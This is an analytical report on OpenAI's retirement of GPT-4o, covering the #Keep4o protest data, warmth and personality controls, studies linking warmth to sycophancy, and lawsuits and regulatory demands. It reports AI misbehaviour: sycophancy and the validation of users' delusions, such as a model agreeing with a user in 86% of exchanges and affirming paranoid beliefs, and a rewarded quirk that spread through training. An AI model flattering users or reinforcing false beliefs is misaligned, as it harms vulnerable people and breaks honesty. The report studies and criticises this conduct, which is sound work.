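The protest began in August 2025 under the hashtag #Keep4o and peaked around the February retirement. According to the Wall Street Journal, more than 20,000 people had signed over half a dozen petitions by then, including one that demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, reported that a single Change.org petition had over 21,000 signatures a few days after the retirement, and that some users were cancelling their subscriptions. Others tried to build their own copies, using the GPT-4o versions still available to developers.

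Three researchers have studied the posts systematically. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined English posts from nine days in August, with two people coding them independently. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages and used GPT-4o mini to classify the 57,419 that were clear enough to interpret.

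| Study | Posts analysed | Period | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 74 Japanese, 76 English | First 48 hours | 78% of Japanese posts, 38% of English posts |
| Lai | 1,482, from 381 accounts | 6–14 August 2025 | 27% |
| Wu | 57,419 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 15% |

The researchers defined attachment differently. Wu's 15% covers only posts that gave trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship as a reason to keep the model, so a post that only mourned it might not count. But in both larger samples, most posts did not express attachment. About 13% of posts in Lai's sample described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 6% described both kinds of dependence.

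Among the 22,879 posts in Wu's sample that gave any reason, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two headings. For many of the protesters, the campaign was both grief over a lost attachment and a rational judgment about lost abilities. These figures make it hard to accept the suggestion in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) that the campaign can be interpreted as grief rather than rational judgment.

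Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, and 42% asked it to keep or restore access. Only 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy. Much of the protest was therefore about OpenAI telling users what it was changing and why, which it had promised to do in May 2025.

Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice used the language of rights more often than other posts did (27.7% against 14.9%), but were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. Lai takes this as a sign that the forced switch turned private complaints into a collective protest. But complaining about losing a choice is already close to talking about rights, so some of the link may come from how Lai defined the two categories.

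None of these samples represents GPT-4o's users as a whole. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, which posted almost ten times each on average. Even if every account belonged to a GPT-4o user, they would make up about 6% of users on the lowest estimate of the total and less than 1% on the highest. Wu has checked the automatic classification of reasons in a sample of 200 posts, but not yet the classification of demands.

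### The users' case and the safety case

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. He also credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said that Jayce, the persona she talked to, had made her more confident, and warned that losing the model could lead some users to suicide. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, and that losing it could feel like losing a friend.

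Others had lost a tool they used for work. One person in Lai's sample called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and said that its removal without notice was a huge blow. Such users had learned how the model behaved and built routines around it, so a replacement with better test scores could still be worse for their work. OpenAI recommended that developers using the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o switch to the ChatGPT version of GPT-5.1, but it shut down that replacement too in July 2026, five months after it shut down the GPT-4o version.

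Users also had a fair complaint about notice. Fifteen days is little time to move a year of creative work, while OpenAI gave developers three months to replace the same version of the model. Many users were also hurt by the date, the day before Valentine's Day. Altman's October assurance strengthens the complaint, though he did not strictly break it, because he had said "at least for now" and in August had already linked the model's future to how many people used it. But people who heard the promise in October could reasonably have expected it to last more than three and a half months.

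GPT-4o built emotional connections by mirroring and encouraging people. Users valued this, but the safety case for withdrawing the model starts from the same quality, which could comfort someone who was lonely and also strengthen a delusion. Munmun De Choudhury, a member of OpenAI's council on well-being, said that the model "kept a lot of people glued to it", which could be harmful. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and said that most involved GPT-4o. The model also features in several lawsuits over users' deaths.

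These cases do not show how much more dangerous GPT-4o was than other models. It was the default in the most popular chatbot for 15 months, so most cases from that period would probably have involved it even if every model had been equally risky. The tests by Kirgis and colleagues, which gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same opening messages, are better evidence that GPT-4o was riskier than GPT-5.

Users also began forming attachments to the model well before the April 2025 update, so rolling back that update could not have undone them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) traces a rise in Reddit posts about emotional attachment and mental health support to May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release.

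VentureBeat reported that some critics went further and saw the protest itself as proof of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee known as Roon posted, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", then deleted the post. But people often object when a company takes away something they rely on, so a protest alone cannot show whether the reliance was healthy. Developers have also asked OpenAI on its forum to keep an old image model that gave a game its look, and old text-to-speech voices because "familiar voices matter", even though a speech model that only reads text aloud cannot flatter its users.

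The safety argument for ending access to GPT-4o is stronger than the users' argument for keeping it indefinitely. Newer models may be able to help someone like Estrella more safely. But the safety argument does not justify a short deadline, because if some users were dangerously attached to GPT-4o, a sudden loss could hurt them most. Naito recommended gradual rollouts and a short period when users can choose either model. OpenAI in effect provided six months of overlap after August, but people outside the company learned the end date only 15 days in advance.

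### Restoring a model that had tested badly

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back days after publishing a sycophancy score for it that was nearly three times the new default model's. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour problems applied to new models, so restoring GPT-4o did not break it. But as in April, OpenAI did what users wanted despite a warning.

Unlike in April, when OpenAI gave everyone a more sycophantic model without telling them, in August it gave one to paying customers who had asked for it and left a less sycophantic model as the default. Adults can reasonably choose a chatbot that scores worse on a sycophancy test.

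The opt-in also greatly reduced the number of people at risk, even if vulnerable users were especially likely to want GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most of them would have been using GPT-4o when it was the default. Under the opt-in, 0.1% of all users chose it. If people with these signs were ten times as likely as others to do so, about 1% of them, or 5,600 people, would have chosen it. That is still a lot of people, and they might have used the model more intensively than most. OpenAI's practice of moving sensitive conversations to another model, which many #Keep4o users resented, was therefore an important safeguard.

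OpenAI's decision was weak in how it managed GPT-4o's return. Altman made keeping the model available depend on how much people used it, which gave its supporters a reason to use it as much as possible rather than move on. OpenAI could instead have announced an end date in August, perhaps six months ahead, and shown GPT-4o's sycophancy score to anyone who selected it. Users would have had the same six months, but they could have planned for the model's removal and made a better-informed choice about using it.

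### Presets and warmth controls

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to let users choose among several default personalities. Nine months later, it offered these personalities as part of the replacement for GPT-4o.

ChatGPT users can now pick the default style or one of six others, called Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. They can also set warmth and enthusiasm separately to More, Default or Less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates these two controls to 19 December 2025, a month after GPT-5.1 introduced several of the styles. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* reports that each change took effect at once in its reviewer's informal weekend trial.

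OpenAI has therefore visibly kept its promise to offer a choice of personalities, but the settings may not replace what people valued in GPT-4o. Many of the protesters described a specific companion, and one wrote that "without the 40, he's not Rui". The settings change how ChatGPT talks, but they can't restore a particular model's habits.

It is harder to tell whether the controls let users turn flattery back on. OpenAI describes them as changing the tone. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the warmer answer to a request for interview tips begins "You've got this", while the less warm one begins with advice to research the company. The reassurance is harmless, though the model has no information about this person's chances.

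OpenAI also tells users that a personality does not change the safety rules ChatGPT follows. Flattery rarely breaks a safety rule, so this offers little reassurance about sycophancy. OpenAI does not say in its guide whether every personality follows the Model Spec's instruction against sycophancy equally well. It recommends Candid for "gut checks" on plans and drafts, where sugarcoating would get in the way, but does not make clear how much sugarcoating to expect from the other styles.

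Some of OpenAI's examples suggest that a friendly tone need not mean more flattery. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, the Friendly answer begins "Probably" and adds that this isn't a moral failing. The Default answer is less direct and begins by reassuring the user that it is normal to start spiralling. However, OpenAI chose the examples, and one harmless question is weak evidence of how the styles would respond to a bad business plan.

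### Evidence on warmth and sycophancy

OpenAI's help pages for the two sets of controls include no sycophancy results. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers increased the warmth of other models or earlier versions of OpenAI's models.

The most thorough of these is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, to give warmer answers. They took 3,667 pairs of messages and answers from real conversations, rewrote each answer in a warmer style with the same content, and trained the models on the results. They then asked the original and warm models questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*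 (2025), describes the method in detail.

Training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests, so a developer who looked only at those could have missed the problem. The researchers also used the same method to train two of the models to be colder. The colder models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the errors.

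ChatGPT's controls may work differently, since OpenAI could apply them through instructions, training or both. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested instructions on two of the open models. The effects were generally smaller and less consistent than those of training, but errors still rose by up to 12 points in one model and 14 in the other when the user stated a false belief. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of 13 small open models, also links more agreeable personas to more validation of users' opinions, though the strength of the link varied widely between models. An explicit persona made some models less sycophantic than a generic prompt did.

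A warm setting therefore risks sycophancy, but this can be avoided. The carefully tuned prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues wrote for GPT-6 Astra largely did so, and OpenAI may have done something similar for the Friendly style. Without results for each setting, users can't know whether the Friendly style avoids sycophancy.

This matters for the argument from adult choice because a person who sets warmth to More is asking for kinder wording, and probably does not expect to hear more often that a false belief is true. The setting also carries over into later chats, so someone who chose it for small talk will still have it when they ask about their medication. Ibrahim and colleagues found one of the largest increases in errors when users were sad, which is when many people most want a warm answer.

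OpenAI has also learned that a personality can affect people who never selected it. It used to offer a style called Nerdy, and had trained its models for it with a separate reward signal that favoured answers mentioning goblins and gremlins. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Its answers therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as ChatGPT's other answers.

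The habit then spread to other styles. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI explained that once training rewards a quirk, later training "can spread or reinforce it elsewhere", especially if developers reuse the model's answers as training data. OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5, which had begun training before staff found the cause, also had the habit.

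A reward for friendliness could spread flattery in the same way. Staff noticed the goblins because they were absurd, and could measure them by searching for a word. It would be much harder to notice that a model had become slightly more willing to praise people's plans.

OpenAI could check for this with existing methods. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini an objective persona, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one, then ran published benchmarks to see whether each behaved as intended before any volunteers talked to it. OpenAI could run its own sycophancy test on all 63 combinations of the seven styles, three warmth levels and three enthusiasm levels. Even comparing the default with Friendly at maximum warmth and enthusiasm would show whether users who want a kinder chatbot also get a less honest one.

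## What courts and regulators have asked of ChatGPT's testing

OpenAI's May 2025 promises about testing ChatGPT were voluntary. Since then, families, state attorneys general, California's legislature and the White House have made demands. Those with legal force mostly concern suicide, children or deception, and none requires a model to pass a sycophancy test before launch. The attorneys general requested such a test in a letter, but OpenAI was free to decline.

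| Demand | Does it bind OpenAI? | Does it require a test before launch? | Can outsiders see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits, since August 2025 | Only through a judgment or settlement | No, though a court could find past testing negligent | Partly, since some evidence is under seal |
| Attorneys general's letter, December 2025 | No | It requests one, for sycophancy | It requests publication before each launch |
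| California's companion-chatbot law, since January 2026 | Yes, if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot | No | Only the self-harm protocol and, from 2027, yearly reports |
| Subpoena from 42 attorneys general, June 2026 | Yes, unless OpenAI contests it | No, it seeks documents | Only if the states release them |
| State lawsuits, since June 2026 | Only through a judgment or settlement | No | The complaints are public |
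| Auditor commitments, December 2026 | No, they are voluntary | Not settled | Not settled |

### The Raine case and GPT-4o's first launch

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns GPT-4o as it ran before that update, and the model's launch in May 2024.

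The Raines allege that Altman brought the launch forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, according to Tech Policy Press. Their lawyers told Time that OpenAI did a week of testing instead of months.

The same allegation appears in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and other later suits. The plaintiffs rely on much of the same public material, so the repetition does not make the allegation better supported. The shared material includes a Washington Post report in which an OpenAI employee said the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and a departing safety leader's statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

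Even if the allegation is true, more time would have helped only if testers had looked for sycophancy, and OpenAI still had no launch test for it eleven months later. Red teamers might have noticed GPT-4o's eagerness to agree anyway, as the Model Behavior team did with HH. The allegation matters more because, if Altman overruled testers in May 2024, the HH decision was not an isolated lapse, and OpenAI would need to change a habit to keep its promise to give testers more weight.

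The Raines also argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but evaluated its safety almost entirely with isolated prompts. They infer how it was tested from the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI's later mental health tests address this weakness by using long or simulated conversations, but adopting better tests doesn't mean OpenAI admitted that the earlier ones were negligent.

The family's amended complaint cites OpenAI's written rules. Guidelines from July 2022 required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm. Before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI changed them to say that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" and must not encourage or enable self-harm. These instructions do not strictly contradict each other, since a crisis counsellor follows both, though Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, calls them contradictory. But following both is much harder for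 a model than refusing, so the change called for more testing. The family alleges that OpenAI did less testing.

### OpenAI's defence

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also said he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI called his use of ChatGPT unauthorised, because its terms bar under-18s and forbid use for self-harm, and said that users accept the product at their "sole risk".

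These defences concern what caused Adam's death and who is responsible for it, but they do not settle how well OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Edelson objected on this point in his reply, accusing the company of ignoring evidence that it had rushed the model to market "without full testing".

The 100 referrals are also weaker evidence than they may seem. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o referred users to help less often as conversations went on, and a chatbot can refer someone to help many times and still encourage them in between. The full transcripts would show whether that happened here, but OpenAI gave them to the court under seal, PC Gamer reports. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) notes that these cases involve private information that requires sensitivity. That is a good reason for the seal, but the seal also prevents the public from checking which messages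 each side chose to quote.

### Suits over delusion and violence

Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario, had used ChatGPT as an ordinary tool for nearly two years before it changed without warning, according to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025). It told him that his musings about mathematics had broken modern cryptography. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the chat logs. He found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%, according to a complaint by the Florida Attorney General. Because these figures come from a count, they are more informative than most of the allegations, but they describe a single case that went badly and can't show how often ChatGPT flatters people in general.

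Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. ChatGPT had allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. Representatives of both estates have sued, his in federal court and hers in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop the federal suit. That lets the case continue but does not establish what ChatGPT did.

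Not all the suits over violence concern sycophancy. The student accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 allegedly asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how to operate a Glock handgun. A model could answer both questions without flattering or agreeing with the user, so the relevant test would be whether it detects that someone is planning an attack.

### Where the cases stand

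On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the California cases, including those of Raine and Brooks, to be coordinated in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, while the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported 12. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

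The litigation could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court was far from deciding whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4o properly.

Coordination lets the plaintiffs share discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents. Georgetown Law asked in 2025 what OpenAI's internal messages showed about its knowledge of sycophancy before the April update. Discovery could answer that and reveal who approved the launch. The plaintiffs' public case about launch approval still relies largely on journalists, former employees and OpenAI's own publications. Even after discovery, the court may keep the most useful documents under seal.

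The lawsuits may already have influenced OpenAI, even without a ruling. To Vima reports that plaintiffs' lawyers credit the suits with pushing the company to retire GPT-4o, though OpenAI publicly attributed the decision to low use and better replacements.

### The states' claims about deception

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general calls sycophancy a "design feature" meant to prolong conversations and sell subscriptions. As evidence, the complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy because "yes" is often the right answer.

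The claim of intent is also stronger than the public evidence. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited sycophancy, and its staff objected to HH. People involved in training told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o updates on millions of choices users made between answers, and that people inside the company credited the model with large gains in daily users. This suggests that OpenAI profited from a model trained to please people, but it doesn't prove that anyone intended the model to flatter them.

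Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They also accuse the company of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

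OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its age-based protections lead the industry. The allegations may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is safer.

California sued OpenAI in November, also accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

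Consumer-protection law gives OpenAI's statements about testing legal weight they lacked when the company made them. A state can argue that a company misled customers by promising a test and not running it, even without a statute on sycophancy. But a company can reduce this risk by saying less about its tests, which would leave outsiders with even less to check.

A settlement could impose more specific duties. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. OpenAI could similarly agree to test for sycophancy before launches and publish the scores, even if no judge had the power to design such a test.

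### The attorneys general's letter

Attorneys general from 42 states and territories first tried asking for changes, in a letter of 9 December 2025 to OpenAI and 12 other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They cited OpenAI's account of 2 May to explain how rewarding thumbs-up ratings can make a model more sycophantic. The copy published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025) lists 16 changes they wanted, several of which go well beyond what OpenAI had promised.

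| What the attorneys general requested | What OpenAI had promised in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tests for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release | Sycophancy evaluations in its deployment process |
| Publication of the results before each rollout | Nothing about publishing results |
| Named executives responsible for these outputs and for releases | Explicit approval of behaviour, by nobody in particular |
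| Safety decisions kept separate from revenue | Nothing |
| Independent audits, and outside testers who may publish without permission | An alpha phase with volunteers, in some cases |
| A recall if the company cannot stem dangerous outputs | Nothing about future recalls |
| Direct notice to users exposed to harmful outputs | Public announcements of updates and their limitations |

One of the main weaknesses of OpenAI's promises was that no one was named as responsible for keeping them, which the request for named executives would fix. Publishing the scores before launch would fix another, because readers could compare them with the launch decision while it was still recent. But the attorneys general asked only for "reasonable and appropriate" tests and set no pass mark, so a bad result need not stop a launch, as with OpenAI's own promises.

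Their definition of a delusional output is also very broad, covering anything false or likely to mislead the user, including answers in which a chatbot presents itself as human. A wrong date in a history answer would qualify. A company that tested for all of this would mostly measure hallucination, and its overall score could improve while its model became more flattering. Scoring hallucination and flattery separately would avoid this problem.

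For recalls, the attorneys general pointed to a federal checklist for consumer products. Withdrawing a chatbot is much easier than recalling a physical product because the company can replace the model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did in about a day in April 2025. Telling users what happened is harder, and direct notice would be useful because someone who had already acted on the model's praise might never read OpenAI's blog.

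The attorneys general also suggested a public response timeline, with 24 hours as an example for high-risk outputs. OpenAI's new system prompt on the night of 27 April would have met that limit if the 24 hours began when the company concluded that day that something was wrong. If they began with Altman's first public admission, the prompt was probably late, and the full rollback certainly was.

The attorneys general wanted companies to commit to the 16 changes by 16 January 2026 and to schedule meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. They warned that inadequate safeguards might violate existing state laws, but their letter can't create new duties. *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reported that OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns. OpenAI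 did not commit to any of the changes in that reply.

Some of the signatories later went to court, including Florida and at least four of the eight states that sued in October. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Matthew Platkin, who signed as New Jersey's attorney general, sued OpenAI in March 2026, after leaving office, on behalf of a woman who blames ChatGPT for severe psychiatric harm.

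On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including user engagement, retention and "model sycophancy", according to TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. The subpoena could give the states the internal test scores that OpenAI has not published, but the public may not see them. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general about the investigation, but none had replied by the time Fortune (2026) published its report.

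### California's companion-chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates chatbots that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT probably falls within the law because people use it for companionship as well as work, though OpenAI could dispute this.

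Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and publish its details. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

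The law does not require a test before launch, and none of these duties concerns sycophancy. If a 40-year-old asks whether to put their savings into a friend's failing restaurant and ChatGPT calls it a brave and brilliant investment, the operator could still have complied fully with the law, because the user knows ChatGPT is an AI, is an adult and has not mentioned self-harm.

From July 2027, operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of times they referred users to crisis services. The office will publish data from the reports. A rise in referrals could mean that the chatbot recognises distress better, that more users are in distress or that more people use it. Like the referral count OpenAI relies on in its defence against the Raines, the number doesn't show what the chatbot told users after referring them.

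### Outside auditors

On 3 December 2026, the White House said OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

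It is not yet clear whether these auditors will examine everyday chatbot behaviour, because that depends on the standards they audit against. If the standards cover only cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and the security of models, an auditor could approve OpenAI's controls without checking whether ChatGPT flatters people. If they also cover how companies approve model behaviour, the auditor could check much that outsiders can't, such as whether OpenAI reviewed each new default model for sycophancy, who signed the approval and which objections they overruled.

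An auditor could confirm these facts without publishing trade secrets or users' conversations. The public would still need at least a short statement of which launches the auditor examined and whether OpenAI followed its own rules. The attorneys general wanted audits that state and federal regulators could review. It is also not yet settled whether OpenAI's new auditors will report to anyone outside the company.
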